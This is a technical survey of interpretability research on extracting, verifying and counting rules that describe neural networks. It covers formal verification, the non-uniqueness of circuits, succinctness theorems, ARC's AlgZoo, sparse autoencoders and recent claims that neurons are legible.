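Tests of whole algorithms have a more general weakness. They rely on an alignment map, which translates the network's activations into the algorithm's variables. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that if this map can be arbitrarily complex, then under fairly weak assumptions any network matches any algorithm with the same outputs. One of these assumptions is that different inputs always produce different activations. A powerful enough map can then recover the input from the activations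 and compute the algorithm's variables itself.

Experiments confirmed the problem on language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. The task was to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to" with the right name, and the maps reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy.

Most researchers avoid this problem by allowing only linear maps, but Sutter and colleagues point out that networks may not store all information linearly. Rules about individual neurons are less prone to the problem, because a rule such as "neuron 7 is above 0.4" leaves the map almost nothing to compute. But such rules can miss information the network spreads across many neurons.

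### Proof

For the tiny network in the first table, a few lines of algebra prove that the rule holds for every input. When the second neuron is off, the next layer's two neurons receive 0.5 and −0.5 times the first neuron's activation. If the first neuron is on, only the neuron with the positive input switches on, and it raises the score for class 1 and lowers the score for class 2.

For larger networks, Prophecy uses a solver called Marabou, which represents the weighted sums as linear equations and each ReLU as a choice between on and off. Marabou then searches for a counterexample, an input that satisfies the rule's conditions but not its conclusion. If it shows that none exists in the region, it has proved the rule there. If it runs out of time first, the rule is neither proved nor disproved.

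Prophecy selects the rule with the highest support for a class and tries to prove it in up to three steps:

1. It limits every input feature and every activation in the layer to the range seen in the supporting examples. For each rival class, it asks Marabou whether the rival can get a higher score.
2. If any rivals remain, it fixes the layer's activations at their values for one supporting example.
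3. If that also fails, it fixes the input to that example.

The last two steps prove very little. Later layers receive only the activations from this layer, so fixing these activations already determines the output. Fixing the input as well amounts to running the network on one image. The procedure therefore always ends in a proof, and users need to know which step produced it. Even a proof from the first step doesn't cover the whole rule, because it excludes inputs that satisfy "neuron 4 is on" with a higher activation than any in the training data.

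Marabou proved the rule for the digit 5 in 15 seconds, at the first step. But the rule is about the last layer, whose ten neurons appear to be the scores for the ten digits. It requires the score for 5 to exceed 2,202.6 and eight of the other scores to be below 1,780. Only the score for 9 could still be higher than the score for 5, because its limit is 2,664. So the rule nearly restates that the network's answer is the digit with the highest score.

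The rule for 2 is about the layer before that, and its proof was incomplete. Marabou showed that 4 through 9 can't beat 2 in the region, but it timed out on 0, 1 and 3. The whole attempt took 20 minutes. Such results are common. The benchmarks in *Marabou 2.0* (2024) include one activation-pattern query that took 2.6 seconds and several that were still undecided after an hour.

The 2019 version narrowed rules differently. After a counterexample, it added to the rule every neuron in the layer that had the same status in all the supporting examples. If the proof still failed, it fixed the whole layer to the pattern of one example, and if that failed too, it discarded the rule. Gopinath and colleagues tried this on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Their network has six hidden layers of 50 neurons each and gives one of five pieces of advice. One rule, which used the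 fifth layer to predict the advice "clear of conflict", covered about 109,000 of 384,221 examples. They proved a narrower version within five minutes, but it fixed 48 of the layer's 50 neurons.

A rule with 48 conditions is hard to read, but it made other proofs easier. Showing that the network advises "clear of conflict" throughout a region of inputs then took only one more proof, that every input in the region satisfies the narrower rule. The two proofs together took 7 minutes, compared with 31 for a direct proof. For a larger region, a direct proof timed out after 12 hours. Dividing the problem with the layer rule brought the longest single job down to just over two hours, although many jobs ran in parallel.

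Another, more readable result is that neither aircraft's speed affects the advice at one particular distance and pair of angles between the aircraft. Experts on the system confirmed that this was valid and said they had not known it.

A proof covers only the network, so it can't establish that an image the network labels 2 really is a 2. Gopinath and colleagues had this problem with a network that predicts noise from an aircraft wing. They had rules for when its error is small, but couldn't prove them because nobody knows the correct answer for every possible input. They set out instead to prove the weaker claim that the outputs stay close to the range seen in training. A proof also doesn't establish cause, since a true rule can include a neuron that has no effect, like the one with an output weight of 0 in the first section.

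### Monitoring and repair

Several uses of Prophecy, such as runtime monitoring, don't require a proof. For monitoring, Prophecy learns rules for correct and incorrect predictions at several layers. It then counts how many rules of each kind a new input satisfies and reports "correct" or "incorrect", whichever kind has more matches, or "uncertain" if there is a tie. The current version can query the decision trees directly instead of searching the rules, which reduces the time needed by about 70% on average.

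The repair tool NNrepair uses the rules as a specification of correct behaviour. It identifies neurons and connections that may be causing failures, then uses a solver to find changes to them that correct those failures. Another tool, AntidoteRT, looks for patterns typical of poisoned inputs, which contain a hidden trigger that an attacker has trained the network to respond to.

These uses need rules that are right often enough, so new data is a suitable test, but the data must resemble the conditions in which the network will operate. The CLIP rule would have been useless as a monitor.

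### How hard is it to check a rule?

Wurm analyses this question in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* for rules of the form φ(x) ⇒ ψ(N(x)), where φ is a condition on the input x and ψ is a condition on the network's output N(x). An example is "If age is above 60, then the risk score is at least 0.5". The analysis also applies to rules about a hidden layer if we treat that layer's activations as the input to the rest of the network.

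Checking such a rule is co-NP-complete for ReLU networks and for Boolean ones. This means that a counterexample is easy to verify once somebody has found it, but nobody knows a method that always finds one, or rules one out, in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the network. (Co-NP-hard means at least this difficult.)

Wurm's proof turns logical formulas, such as "(a or b) and (not a or c)", into networks. For inputs between 0 and 1, a network's output can reach 1 if and only if some choice of true and false for the variables makes its formula true. The rule "for all inputs between 0 and 1, the output is below 1" therefore holds exactly when the formula can never be true. A fast way to check rules would also be a fast way to decide whether any given formula can be true, which is a famously hard problem.

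Checking a rule is difficult because each hidden neuron can be on or off. Once we know which neurons are on, the network is linear and the check is easy. But the ACAS Xu network has 300 hidden neurons, which allow up to 2^300 on/off patterns, or about 2 × 10^90. Solvers can rule out many patterns at once, so some proofs take only seconds, but no solver is likely to be fast on every network. A time-out is therefore not evidence for or against the rule. The difficulty remains even for simple rules that test one feature at a time.

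Wurm also proves that it is co-NP-hard to decide whether any ReLU network could obey all the rules in a set, and that it is co-NP-hard to decide whether the rules allow only one output for each input. Another theorem shows that if a finite, consistent set of these rules fixes a ReLU network's numerical output for every input, that output must be the same for every input. Otherwise, there is a small region where the output varies but each rule's condition is either true throughout or false throughout. Shifting the outputs slightly within this region gives a different network that obeys the same rules.

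The theorem applies only to exact numerical outputs, so the threshold rule for the XOR network still determines every "yes" and "no". The theorem also doesn't rule out a formula such as "y = x1 + x2 when only h1 is on", because the formula's conclusion refers to the input as well as the output.

### When several descriptions fit

A description can score perfectly on every test without being the only correct one. In the XOR network with the duplicate neuron h3, we can remove either h2 or h3 and the rest still computes XOR, so "h1 and not h2" and "h1 and not h3" both describe the network.

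In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted how many descriptions fit networks small enough to search exhaustively. In one network, which had two hidden layers of three neurons and had learned XOR, they found 85 circuits, or parts that compute XOR perfectly by themselves. The circuits had an average of 536 consistent readings each as a set of logic gates, for a total of about 45,500 descriptions. They also took two candidate algorithms and searched for places where the network might implement them. Both algorithms could be mapped onto the network with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, in 159 different ways altogether.

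The median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number but did not make the reading unique.

Larger models show similar problems. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports structurally different circuits that do the same job in language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. According to *Certified Circuits* (2026), replacing a few examples of a concept with equivalent ones can produce a substantially different circuit. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) reports that results vary widely even between samples from the same data, and recommends repeating each analysis on resampled data and reporting how stable the result is.

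In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) also varied the method of analysis, asking whether two competent analysts would give a regulator compatible accounts of how GPT-2 small performs the task about John and Mary. Mahale tried 15,840 combinations of published settings, 7,561 of which produced a circuit, and converted each circuit into a short statement about how the model works.

Two such statements differed 73.2% of the time. The most common statement attributed the behaviour to many components in the early layers, and the next most common attributed it to a few in the late layers. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their connections. Even with the most influential setting held fixed, 59.4% of pairs still disagreed.

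*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* suggests that the circuits are interchangeable versions of one mechanism. Mahale tested this and found almost no relationship between what the different circuits do. The two studies may not conflict, since the first varied the inputs and the second also varied the method. The circuits weren't arbitrary, since at a fixed size their statements agreed more often than those from random circuits. Mahale's result covers only one model and one task, but it is a good reason to distrust a circuit that comes from a single analysis.

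### Which description is "the" rule?

If two rule sets match the network on every input, someone who only wants to predict its outputs can use either, and the shorter one is usually better. The choice matters much more to someone who wants to know how the network reaches its answer, because two rule sets can predict the same outputs on every normal input but different outputs after a change inside the network.

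Simplicity can't always determine which explanation to choose. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes two minimal explanations that swap under a symmetry of the model, so no criterion that respects the symmetry can be used to choose between them. Neurons h2 and h3 are an example. The best description there is probably "h1 and neither h2 nor h3", which is longer but mentions both causes.

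*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) argues that networks contain implicit explanations and that a proposed explanation can be faithful to a network in a well-defined sense. Several explanations can be faithful at once, so this doesn't justify calling one of them "the" algorithm. Méloux and colleagues suggest either accepting any explanation that is good enough for a stated purpose, or adopting stricter criteria, such as requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out.

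A less detailed language can also remove some of the differences, as when networks with different connections gave the same D-RASP program.

Sun and Toneva take a similar approach in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*. They treat two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. To compare two networks, their method makes variants of each by changing parts that don't affect its behaviour on the task. It then checks whether a network's activations resemble those of its own variants more than those of the other network. A score near 1 means the method can't distinguish the two groups, and a score near 0 means it nearly always can.

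The first test of the method used six handwritten RASP programs, with 100 different networks produced for each. All six programs check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, four by sorting the list and two by counting duplicates. Networks with the same program had high scores. The average was 0.43 between different sorting programs but only 0.01 between sorting and counting programs, so the method also detected how closely the programs were related. On the task about John and Mary, the average score between GPT-2 and Pythia models was 0.13, much lower than within either family. This agrees with earlier studies that found different circuits in the two families.

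The method can show that two networks probably work in the same way without anyone describing how. If a small model and a large one match in this way, an explanation of the small one might also apply to the large one. However, researchers must first know which parts of a network are irrelevant to the task, and for language models Sun and Toneva took this from published circuits. Mahale's results suggest that another reasonable analysis might have found different circuits, which would have changed the variants and perhaps the scores.

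## How large do the rules become as networks grow?

One way to describe a ReLU network exactly is to list the activation patterns it can produce and give the formula that applies under each. The list grows with the number of patterns.

### Counting activation patterns

A layer of n ReLU neurons has at most 2^n on/off patterns, or about 1.3 × 10^30 for 100 neurons. If the layer has few inputs, most of these patterns can't occur. With two inputs, each neuron splits the plane of possible inputs along a straight line and is on for one side and off for the other. A hundred neurons give 100 lines, and each region between the lines has its own pattern.

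*A Framework for the construction of upper bounds* (2018) counts the regions by adding boundaries one at a time. The tenth line, for example, crosses the nine earlier lines at up to nine points, so it passes through up to ten regions and cuts each in two. In the same way, the first line adds one region, the second up to two and the hundredth up to 100. The plane starts as one region, so 100 lines divide it into at most 1 + (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 5,051 regions.

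For d inputs, the limit is

number of patterns ≤ C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i neurons from n. For n = 100 and d = 2, this gives 1 + 100 + 4,950 = 5,051 again. *Compelling ReLU Networks to Exhibit Exponentially Many Linear Regions at Initialization* (2023) takes the formula from a theorem by Zaslavsky. In the plane, a layer reaches the limit if every two lines cross and no three meet at one point. The two lines of the XOR network, x1 + x2 = 0 and x1 + x2 = 1, are parallel, so that network has three patterns instead of four.

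The reduction shrinks quickly as inputs are added. With 10 inputs, 100 neurons can have about 19 trillion patterns, and with 100 or more inputs the limit is 2^100 again.

Extra layers also raise the limit. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) lists bounds for networks with several layers. With two inputs and three layers of 100 neurons, the largest possible number of regions is between 12.6 million and 129 billion. A single layer of 300 neurons can have at most 45,151, although it also has far fewer weights.

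These figures are for the most complicated network of a given shape. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019) argues that deep networks have far fewer patterns than the maximum. It also shows that merging patterns that share a formula usually shortens the list very little, because most patterns have their own formula.

### Every ReLU network is a decision tree

A decision tree can organise the list of patterns by testing one neuron at a time. The XOR network becomes this tree:

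1. If x1 + x2 is at most 0, then y = 0.
2. Otherwise, if x1 + x2 is at most 1, then y = x1 + x2.
3. Otherwise, y = 2 − x1 − x2.

The tree is right for all real-valued inputs, because each branch keeps the formula as well as the pattern.

Suppose we add a second hidden layer with one neuron, k = ReLU(h1 − 2·h2 − 0.5). On branch 1 this neuron is always off. On branch 2 it is on when x1 + x2 is above 0.5, and on branch 3 it is on when x1 + x2 is below 1.5. Because a single neuron can require a different test on each branch, the tree can grow much faster than the network.

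*Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) proves that every feed-forward ReLU network has an exactly equivalent tree, and notes that finding and storing all the regions is difficult. *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks* (2023) gives an algorithm that builds such a tree from the weights.

A reader seldom gains much from the resulting tree. For a network that reads 784-pixel images of handwritten digits and has four layers of 256 neurons, like the one on which Geng and colleagues tested NeuroLogic, each path through the tree tests up to 1,024 neurons. Each test compares a weighted sum of up to 784 pixels with a limit, so one path can contain up to about 800,000 coefficients, while the whole network has about 400,000 weights. Following the path for one image yields the exact linear formula that applies to that image and its close neighbours, but a reader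 learns little from it about other images.

The network is in effect a compressed form of the tree. *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks* (Lee and Jaakkola, 2019) presents networks in which M neurons represent a tree with 2^M leaves, so 30 neurons can represent more than a billion leaves. The networks can be this small because different branches of the tree share the same weights. Writing out the tree undoes this sharing, which makes the result far larger than the network. The exact translation of a small transformer into D-RASP similarly ran to 16 million lines. Methods that produce short descriptions usually give up exactness, as ECLAIRE did when it described a ten-feature XOR network in 87 rules.

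### Succinctness

The length of a description also depends on the language it is written in. In *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin compare languages by their succinctness, or how small a description of a given set of strings can be in each language.

For example, a one-sentence rule can describe all strings of 0s and 1s whose 20th symbol from the end is 1. But an automaton that is in one state at a time needs a separate state for each possible sequence of the last 20 symbols, which makes 2^20 states, or about a million. Each further step back doubles the number, so the blow-up is exponential. In a doubly exponential blow-up, the exponent itself grows exponentially, as in 2^(2^N).

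Bergsträßer and colleagues prove that turning a transformer into an automaton can cause a doubly exponential blow-up. Their proof relies on small transformers that can check very long counts. The first ingredient is a string of numbered blocks:

0000 a # 0001 b # 0010 a # … # 1111 b #

At each #, an attention head attends to the previous #, and the network checks that the four-digit address has gone up by one. It also checks that the addresses start at 0000 and end at 1111, so the shortest string that passes has 16 blocks. Each extra digit in the address doubles that number but makes the network only slightly larger.

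The second exponential comes from using the contents of the blocks as digits. If each block holds a 0 or a 1 in place of its letter, 16 blocks hold a 16-digit binary number. The transformer can require the next 16 blocks to hold the next number, and so on from all 0s to all 1s. To check a digit, a head finds the most recent earlier block with the same address, which holds the same digit of the previous number. A valid string now has to contain all 65,536 numbers. With ten-digit addresses, the numbers have 1,024 digits and there are about 1.8 × 10^308 of them. (The published proof reaches counts of this size by encoding the steps of a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer, as a tiling puzzle.)

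An automaton that accepts only the counting strings needs more than 2^(2^N) states because the strings are so long. If an automaton accepts a string with at least as many symbols as it has states, it must visit some state twice. Deleting the symbols read between the two visits leaves a shorter string that it also accepts. An automaton therefore has more states than its shortest accepted string has symbols.

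The same argument limits recurrent networks, because one with D hidden numbers of k bits each has only 2^(kD) possible states. With 100 numbers of 16 bits, that is 2^1,600, or about 4 × 10^481. The network needs kD to be at least 2^N to have 2^(2^N) states, so its size must grow exponentially with N. Ten-digit addresses require 1,024 bits, which is easy to provide, but 40-digit addresses require about a trillion.

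Linear temporal logic, which describes strings by the order of their symbols ("every b comes directly after an a"), also needs exponentially long formulas for the counting strings. Bergsträßer and colleagues show that every transformer of the type they study can be converted into a formula that is at most exponentially larger. Conversely, any formula in this logic can be converted into a transformer that is at most polynomially larger. A formula therefore can't be much shorter than the smallest equivalent transformer, although a trained transformer may be much larger than the smallest one.

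Compact descriptions are harder to check. Two basic questions are whether a transformer accepts any string at all (emptiness) and whether two transformers accept the same strings (equivalence). For a deterministic automaton, whose current state and input symbol determine its next state, a computer can answer both in polynomial time. For these transformers, both are EXPSPACE-complete, meaning they are among the hardest problems solvable with exponential memory. Under standard assumptions, every algorithm needs doubly exponential time in the worst case. Even a rule as short as "the network rejects every string" is this hard to check, because checking it means deciding emptiness.

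The theorems apply to transformers in which each attention head copies from exactly one position. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* leaves the succinctness of softmax attention, which real transformers use, for future work. Succinctness also differs from computational power, since these restricted transformers can't compute parity for strings of every length, although a two-neuron recurrent network can.

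### Why a trained network may still have a short description

All of these results are worst cases. A proof that transformers are doubly exponentially more succinct than automata needs only one family of languages with that gap. Other languages may have short descriptions in both forms, and so may a particular trained network. One transformer in the D-RASP study could be described in three lines of code.

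The transformers in the proof are also unlikely to result from ordinary training. With ten-digit addresses, the shortest string they accept is longer than any dataset could hold, so the training data could never include a string they accept. Bergsträßer and colleagues say the evidence is mixed on whether transformers can learn succinct solutions. They suggest looking for types of transformer that can't store such large counters, because these might be easier to check.

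The theorems therefore don't establish how hard it is to describe the networks that training produces, and we can only find out by trying to describe them.

### AlgZoo

*AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) is a collection of small networks that the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI safety, published for this purpose. ARC trained recurrent networks and transformers with 8 to 1,408 parameters on simple algorithmic tasks. The largest network that its researchers think they more or less fully understand has 32 parameters. They put substantial effort into another with 432 parameters but failed to understand it fully.

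Most of the work was on the task of finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. For the list 0.5, 1.2, 0.8, the answer is position 3. The networks for this task are recurrent, have no biases, and give a score for each position after reading the whole list. The accuracies below are for lists of numbers drawn from a normal distribution.

| Hidden neurons | Numbers in the list | Parameters | Accuracy | Understood? |
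|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | over 99.99% | yes |
| 4 | 3 | 32 | 98.5% | more or less |
| 16 | 10 | 432 | 95.3% | no |

With two numbers, the second-largest is simply the smaller. Hilton gives weights for a perfect two-neuron network. For a list u, v, it works as follows:

after u: h1 = ReLU(u), h2 = ReLU(−u)
after v: h1 = ReLU(v − u), h2 = ReLU(u − v)
score of position 1 = h1 − h2 = v − u
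score of position 2 = h2 − h1 = u − v

If u is smaller, position 1 gets the higher score, and if v is smaller, position 2 does.

The trained network has weights with the same signs but less tidy values. The difference between its two scores is p·u − q·v, where p and q are positive numbers that depend on the activation pattern. There are six regions to check. In four, knowing which of p and q is larger is enough to show that the answer is right. The correct boundary, u = v, runs through the other two, so p and q must be almost equal there. They differ by about 1 part in 2,000, which tilts the network's boundary slightly. A tilt of this size implies an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate.

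### Mechanistic estimates and surprise accounting

This calculation is a mechanistic estimate because it predicts the network's accuracy by reasoning from the weights. Winer (2026) admits in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* that ARC has no clear definition of "mechanistic", but explains that such an estimate must never assume that unseen behaviour resembles behaviour already seen. Testing the network on 1,000 random lists and reporting the average makes that assumption.

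One of the two ways ARC judges an estimate is to compare its error with that of random sampling for the same amount of computation. Sampling is hard to beat. For a network that is right 95.3% of the time, 10,000 test runs typically measure its accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. For the two-neuron network, the mechanistic estimate does much better than sampling because it takes only a handful of operations, while sampling needs tens of thousands of runs to measure such a rare error.

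The other is surprise accounting, which measures in bits how much an explanation leaves to coincidence. A yes-or-no check that could have gone either way adds 1 bit. An agreement between two numbers to 1 part in 2,048 adds 11 bits, because 2^11 = 2,048. The total also includes any surprise about the network's accuracy that remains after the explanation, but here that is close to zero.

| What the explanation checks | Bits |
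|---|---|
| The signs of all 10 weights | 10 |
| Whether each of four hidden weights is larger than 1 in size | 4 |
| Which of p and q is larger, in four regions | 4 |
| That p and q almost match, in two regions | 22 |
| Total | 40 |

ARC considers a network fully understood if this total is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation used to select its weights. Hilton finds it plausible that this network meets that standard, because training probably had to make p and q almost equal to reach such high accuracy.

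Checking every region separately stops working as networks grow. Each new number in the list acts like another layer, so the 16 neurons in the 432-parameter network produce 160 on/off values over ten steps, which allow up to 2^160 patterns, or about 10^48. The network's weights contain only 13,824 bits at 32 bits each, and selecting them can't have used more bits than that. An explanation that uses a bit for each of millions of regions therefore can't count as full understanding, even if every check is correct.

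For the 32-parameter network, ARC reduced the number of checks by using approximate symmetries between parts of the network. The resulting estimate was roughly as efficient as sampling. The analysis also helped ARC build a better network of the same kind by hand, with 99.99% accuracy.

### The network with 432 parameters

Neither method was enough for the largest of the three networks, so ARC looked for neurons with recognisable roles. Neurons 2 and 4 form a nearly separate unit, and for each new number x they approximately compute

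new n2 = n2 + n4
new n4 = ReLU(x − n2 − n4)

For the list 0.5, 1.2, 0.8, this gives:

| Number read | n2 | n4 | n2 + n4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |

Neuron 2 holds the previous maximum, neuron 4 holds the amount by which the latest number exceeds it, and their sum is the largest number so far (or 0 if every number is negative).

Neuron 1 combines these with two other neurons to find the largest number when one particular position is left out. Such "leave-one-out" maxima are useful for this task because if leaving out a position lowers the maximum, that position held the largest number, and the new maximum is the second-largest. ARC used this idea to build by hand a network with 22 hidden neurons that was 99% accurate.

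That did not explain the trained network. ARC had described five of the network's 16 neurons, and most of the other 11 have dense connections. The researchers could not match most of the trained neurons with those in the handmade version. Nor could they account for the errors in their approximations, which matter more for the more complex neurons.

### How this standard differs from rule extraction

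Despite this failure, the 432-parameter network can still be described by rules. "Neuron 2 holds the previous maximum" is a good rule about an activation, and it is approximately true. A one-line rule for the whole network, "answer with the position of the second-largest number", has a fidelity of 95.3% simply because that is the network's accuracy. This rule would pass the 90% criterion that Huang and colleagues used for decompiled transformers.

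But that rule only restates the task. It doesn't mention any neurons, and it mispredicts the network's output in exactly the 4.7% of cases where the network makes a mistake. A mechanistic estimate has to account for those mistakes, because it must derive the accuracy from the weights. It doesn't have to be readable, though, since an algorithm could produce an accurate estimate from thousands of intermediate numbers that mean nothing to a person. Hilton describes ARC's approach as ambitious and mechanistic, but perhaps not "interpretability".

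AlgZoo therefore applies a stricter and somewhat different test than most rule extraction does. Its results are still discouraging for anyone who hopes to explain a large network completely, because the task is trivial, the network is tiny, and researchers had access to every weight.

### Progress since January 2026

In a comment on *AlgZoo*, one reader reported that a formula closely fitted the activations of four neurons in the 432-parameter network (R² = 0.992, where 1 is a perfect fit). The formula used the two largest numbers so far and how long ago the largest appeared. Another reader found that disabling almost any neuron greatly reduced accuracy, and that the network became 100% accurate when every number except the two largest was set to zero. The smaller numbers therefore seem to cause its mistakes. These findings are useful, but they come from running the network, and a mechanistic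 estimate would have to derive them from the weights.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has concentrated on general methods of estimation. *Competing with sampling* (Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues, 2025) proposed the "matching sampling principle", a conjecture that some mechanistic estimate can always do at least as well as random sampling. In May 2026, ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reported a successful method for feed-forward networks with random weights, which passes an approximate probability distribution through the layers instead of individual inputs. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the computation.

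These networks are much larger than those in AlgZoo, but they are untrained. The method assumes that activations roughly follow a bell curve and tracks only the simplest deviations from it, but training can make more complicated deviations important. It also gets worse as networks get deeper. ARC has since launched a contest, run jointly with AIcrowd, to improve estimates for random networks. AIcrowd calls methods for trained networks "the ultimate goal, and remarkably hard".

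A more ambitious conjecture, that some mechanistic estimate is always better than sampling by a small but definite margin, failed in December 2026. Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026), in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, report that an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to one version, and that they verified the counterexample in the proof checker Lean. The main version is now very likely false too. ARC had hoped to use this margin as a formal substitute for the vague word "mechanistic", so that AI systems could search for good estimates on their own. The counterexample doesn't affect the matching sampling principle, which remains unproved, and Hilton and colleagues regard it as only a small setback for their wider programme.

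## Can rules describe what happens inside large language models?

Unlike ARC's estimates, a rule about a large language model can be useful without accounting for every weight. But its hidden predicate must have one clear meaning and be reliably linked to the model's behaviour. The rule "if neuron 7 is above 0.4, the model refuses the request" explains little if neuron 7 is sometimes high because the user asks about weapons and sometimes because the text is in Portuguese. It is also a poor rule if the neuron leads to refusal in one context and has no effect in another. Hugging Face's *J-Space* sets similar conditions for accepting that researchers have found a concept inside a model. They must be able to identify it, show that it affects the answer, and show that the model uses the same representation in different contexts.

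### Mixed neurons and superposition

Some neurons, which researchers call polysemantic, respond to things that seem unrelated. A well-known one in an image network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, and looked for a better one.

The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons. In a simple example from Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, neurons 1 and 2 together mean "cat", 1 and 3 mean "chair", and 2 and 3 mean "bread". Three neurons could store just as many concepts with one neuron for each, but 30 neurons form 435 pairs. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes a network Anthropic trained that had to store 400 features with only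 30 neurons.

The scheme works only if few concepts are present at once. If a text mentions both a cat and a chair, all three neurons are on, so "bread" seems to be present too. The scheme also makes single neurons useless as predicates. "Neuron 1 is on" means "cat or chair", and in a network with 30 neurons it could mean any of 29 concepts.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to undo this mixing. It rewrites a list of activations x as a sum of features from a large dictionary:

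strength of feature j = ReLU(e_j · x + b_j)
x ≈ sum over features of (strength of feature j × d_j)

Here e_j is a list of weights that detects the feature, b_j is a constant, and d_j is the pattern of activations that the feature stands for. Training adjusts all of them so that the sum comes close to x while few features are active.

In the example, "cat" corresponds to the activations (1, 1, 0). If the detecting weights for each concept equal its own pattern and every constant is −1, the strengths for this input are 2 − 1 = 1 for "cat" and 1 − 1 = 0 for both "chair" and "bread". "The cat feature is active" is a better predicate than any statement about one neuron.

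Anthropic first applied the method to a model with a single layer, then scaled it up to Claude 3 Sonnet, a production model, in 2024. But the features only approximate the activations. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated how much worse a model predicts text when one layer's activations are replaced with an autoencoder's version of them. The model usually did only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. Rules about an autoencoder's features would miss whatever it failed to copy.

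### The case that neurons are already legible

In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that most of this untangling was unnecessary. Cammarata had helped find some of the early evidence for superposition, but argued that researchers, Cammarata included, had misread that evidence.

Much of it came from InceptionV1, an image classifier whose last layer had almost no neurons that people could easily interpret. Cammarata retrained it with architectural improvements that have since become common, keeping its size and training data the same, and found 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also easy to interpret. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader concepts, such as cars in general rather than one kind of car. If small networks packed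 unrelated concepts together to save space, those neurons should have looked more mixed.

A famous circuit in the same network seemed to spread a car feature across several dog neurons to store it for later use. Cammarata now points out that no later neuron uses that combination. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks the neuron for cats and cars responds to a V shape that they share.

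Earlier interpretability ratings of neurons in language models were very low. In Anthropic's one-layer model of 2023, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14. A project that Cammarata started at OpenAI the same year found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its least strict measure. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model, Cammarata now estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained.

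A pole is either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's activation. In many current models, a neuron passes one weighted sum through a smooth function and multiplies the result by another weighted sum, so its activation can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive. A neuron that has one role when positive and an unrelated role when negative counts as two clean poles. If a neuron's two poles were independent, only 81% of neurons would have both clean. This matters little for rules, because "neuron 7 is above 2" and "neuron 7 is below −2" can be separate predicates.

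The meaning of "one job" matters more. Cammarata explains most of the remaining mixtures by recursive generalization, in which a neuron gains new but related uses during training. One neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and finally to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Another responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to other voyages and steam engines. This history explains why the uses share a neuron, but not which one applies to the current text. A rule that treated the first neuron as a sign of home repairs would fail on an unrelated word containing "iy".

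Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one thing and on how many weak activations the audit includes. The percentages are still so far from the 2023 ratings that a change of threshold alone seems unlikely to explain the gap. Cammarata credits better tools as well as newer models.

### Testing the claim

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a November paper from Goodfire that Cammarata co-authored, reports more detailed measurements. The team studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to only a few of its many feed-forward networks. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the activations in those networks to zero raised the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from activations in the top or bottom 3% of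 its range of values, which suggests where to put the thresholds when extracting rules.

AI agents then wrote a short description of each neuron, and another model used the description to predict when the neuron would fire. The model distinguished passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy because random text rarely resembles the passages that activate a given neuron. False alarms also make up a larger share of the predicted activations when a neuron is rarely active, as they did for the labels of image neurons. If 3% of passages activate a neuron, and the predictions are correct for 95% of those passages and 95% of the rest, only 37% of the passages predicted to activate the neuron would do so.

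A harder test replaced a neuron's strong activations with values simulated from its description. This repaired 73% as much of the damage from switching the neuron off as the best possible replacement would. The description therefore captures much, but not all, of what the rest of the model uses from the neuron. Tigges and colleagues also acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

Later that month, Anthropic published its own study of neurons, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), which focuses on what a neuron contributes rather than what makes it fire. Each neuron multiplies a fixed list of numbers by its activation and adds the result to the transformer's running total, the residual stream. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled. A neuron's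 contribution also kept roughly the same meaning when they moved it to most other layers.

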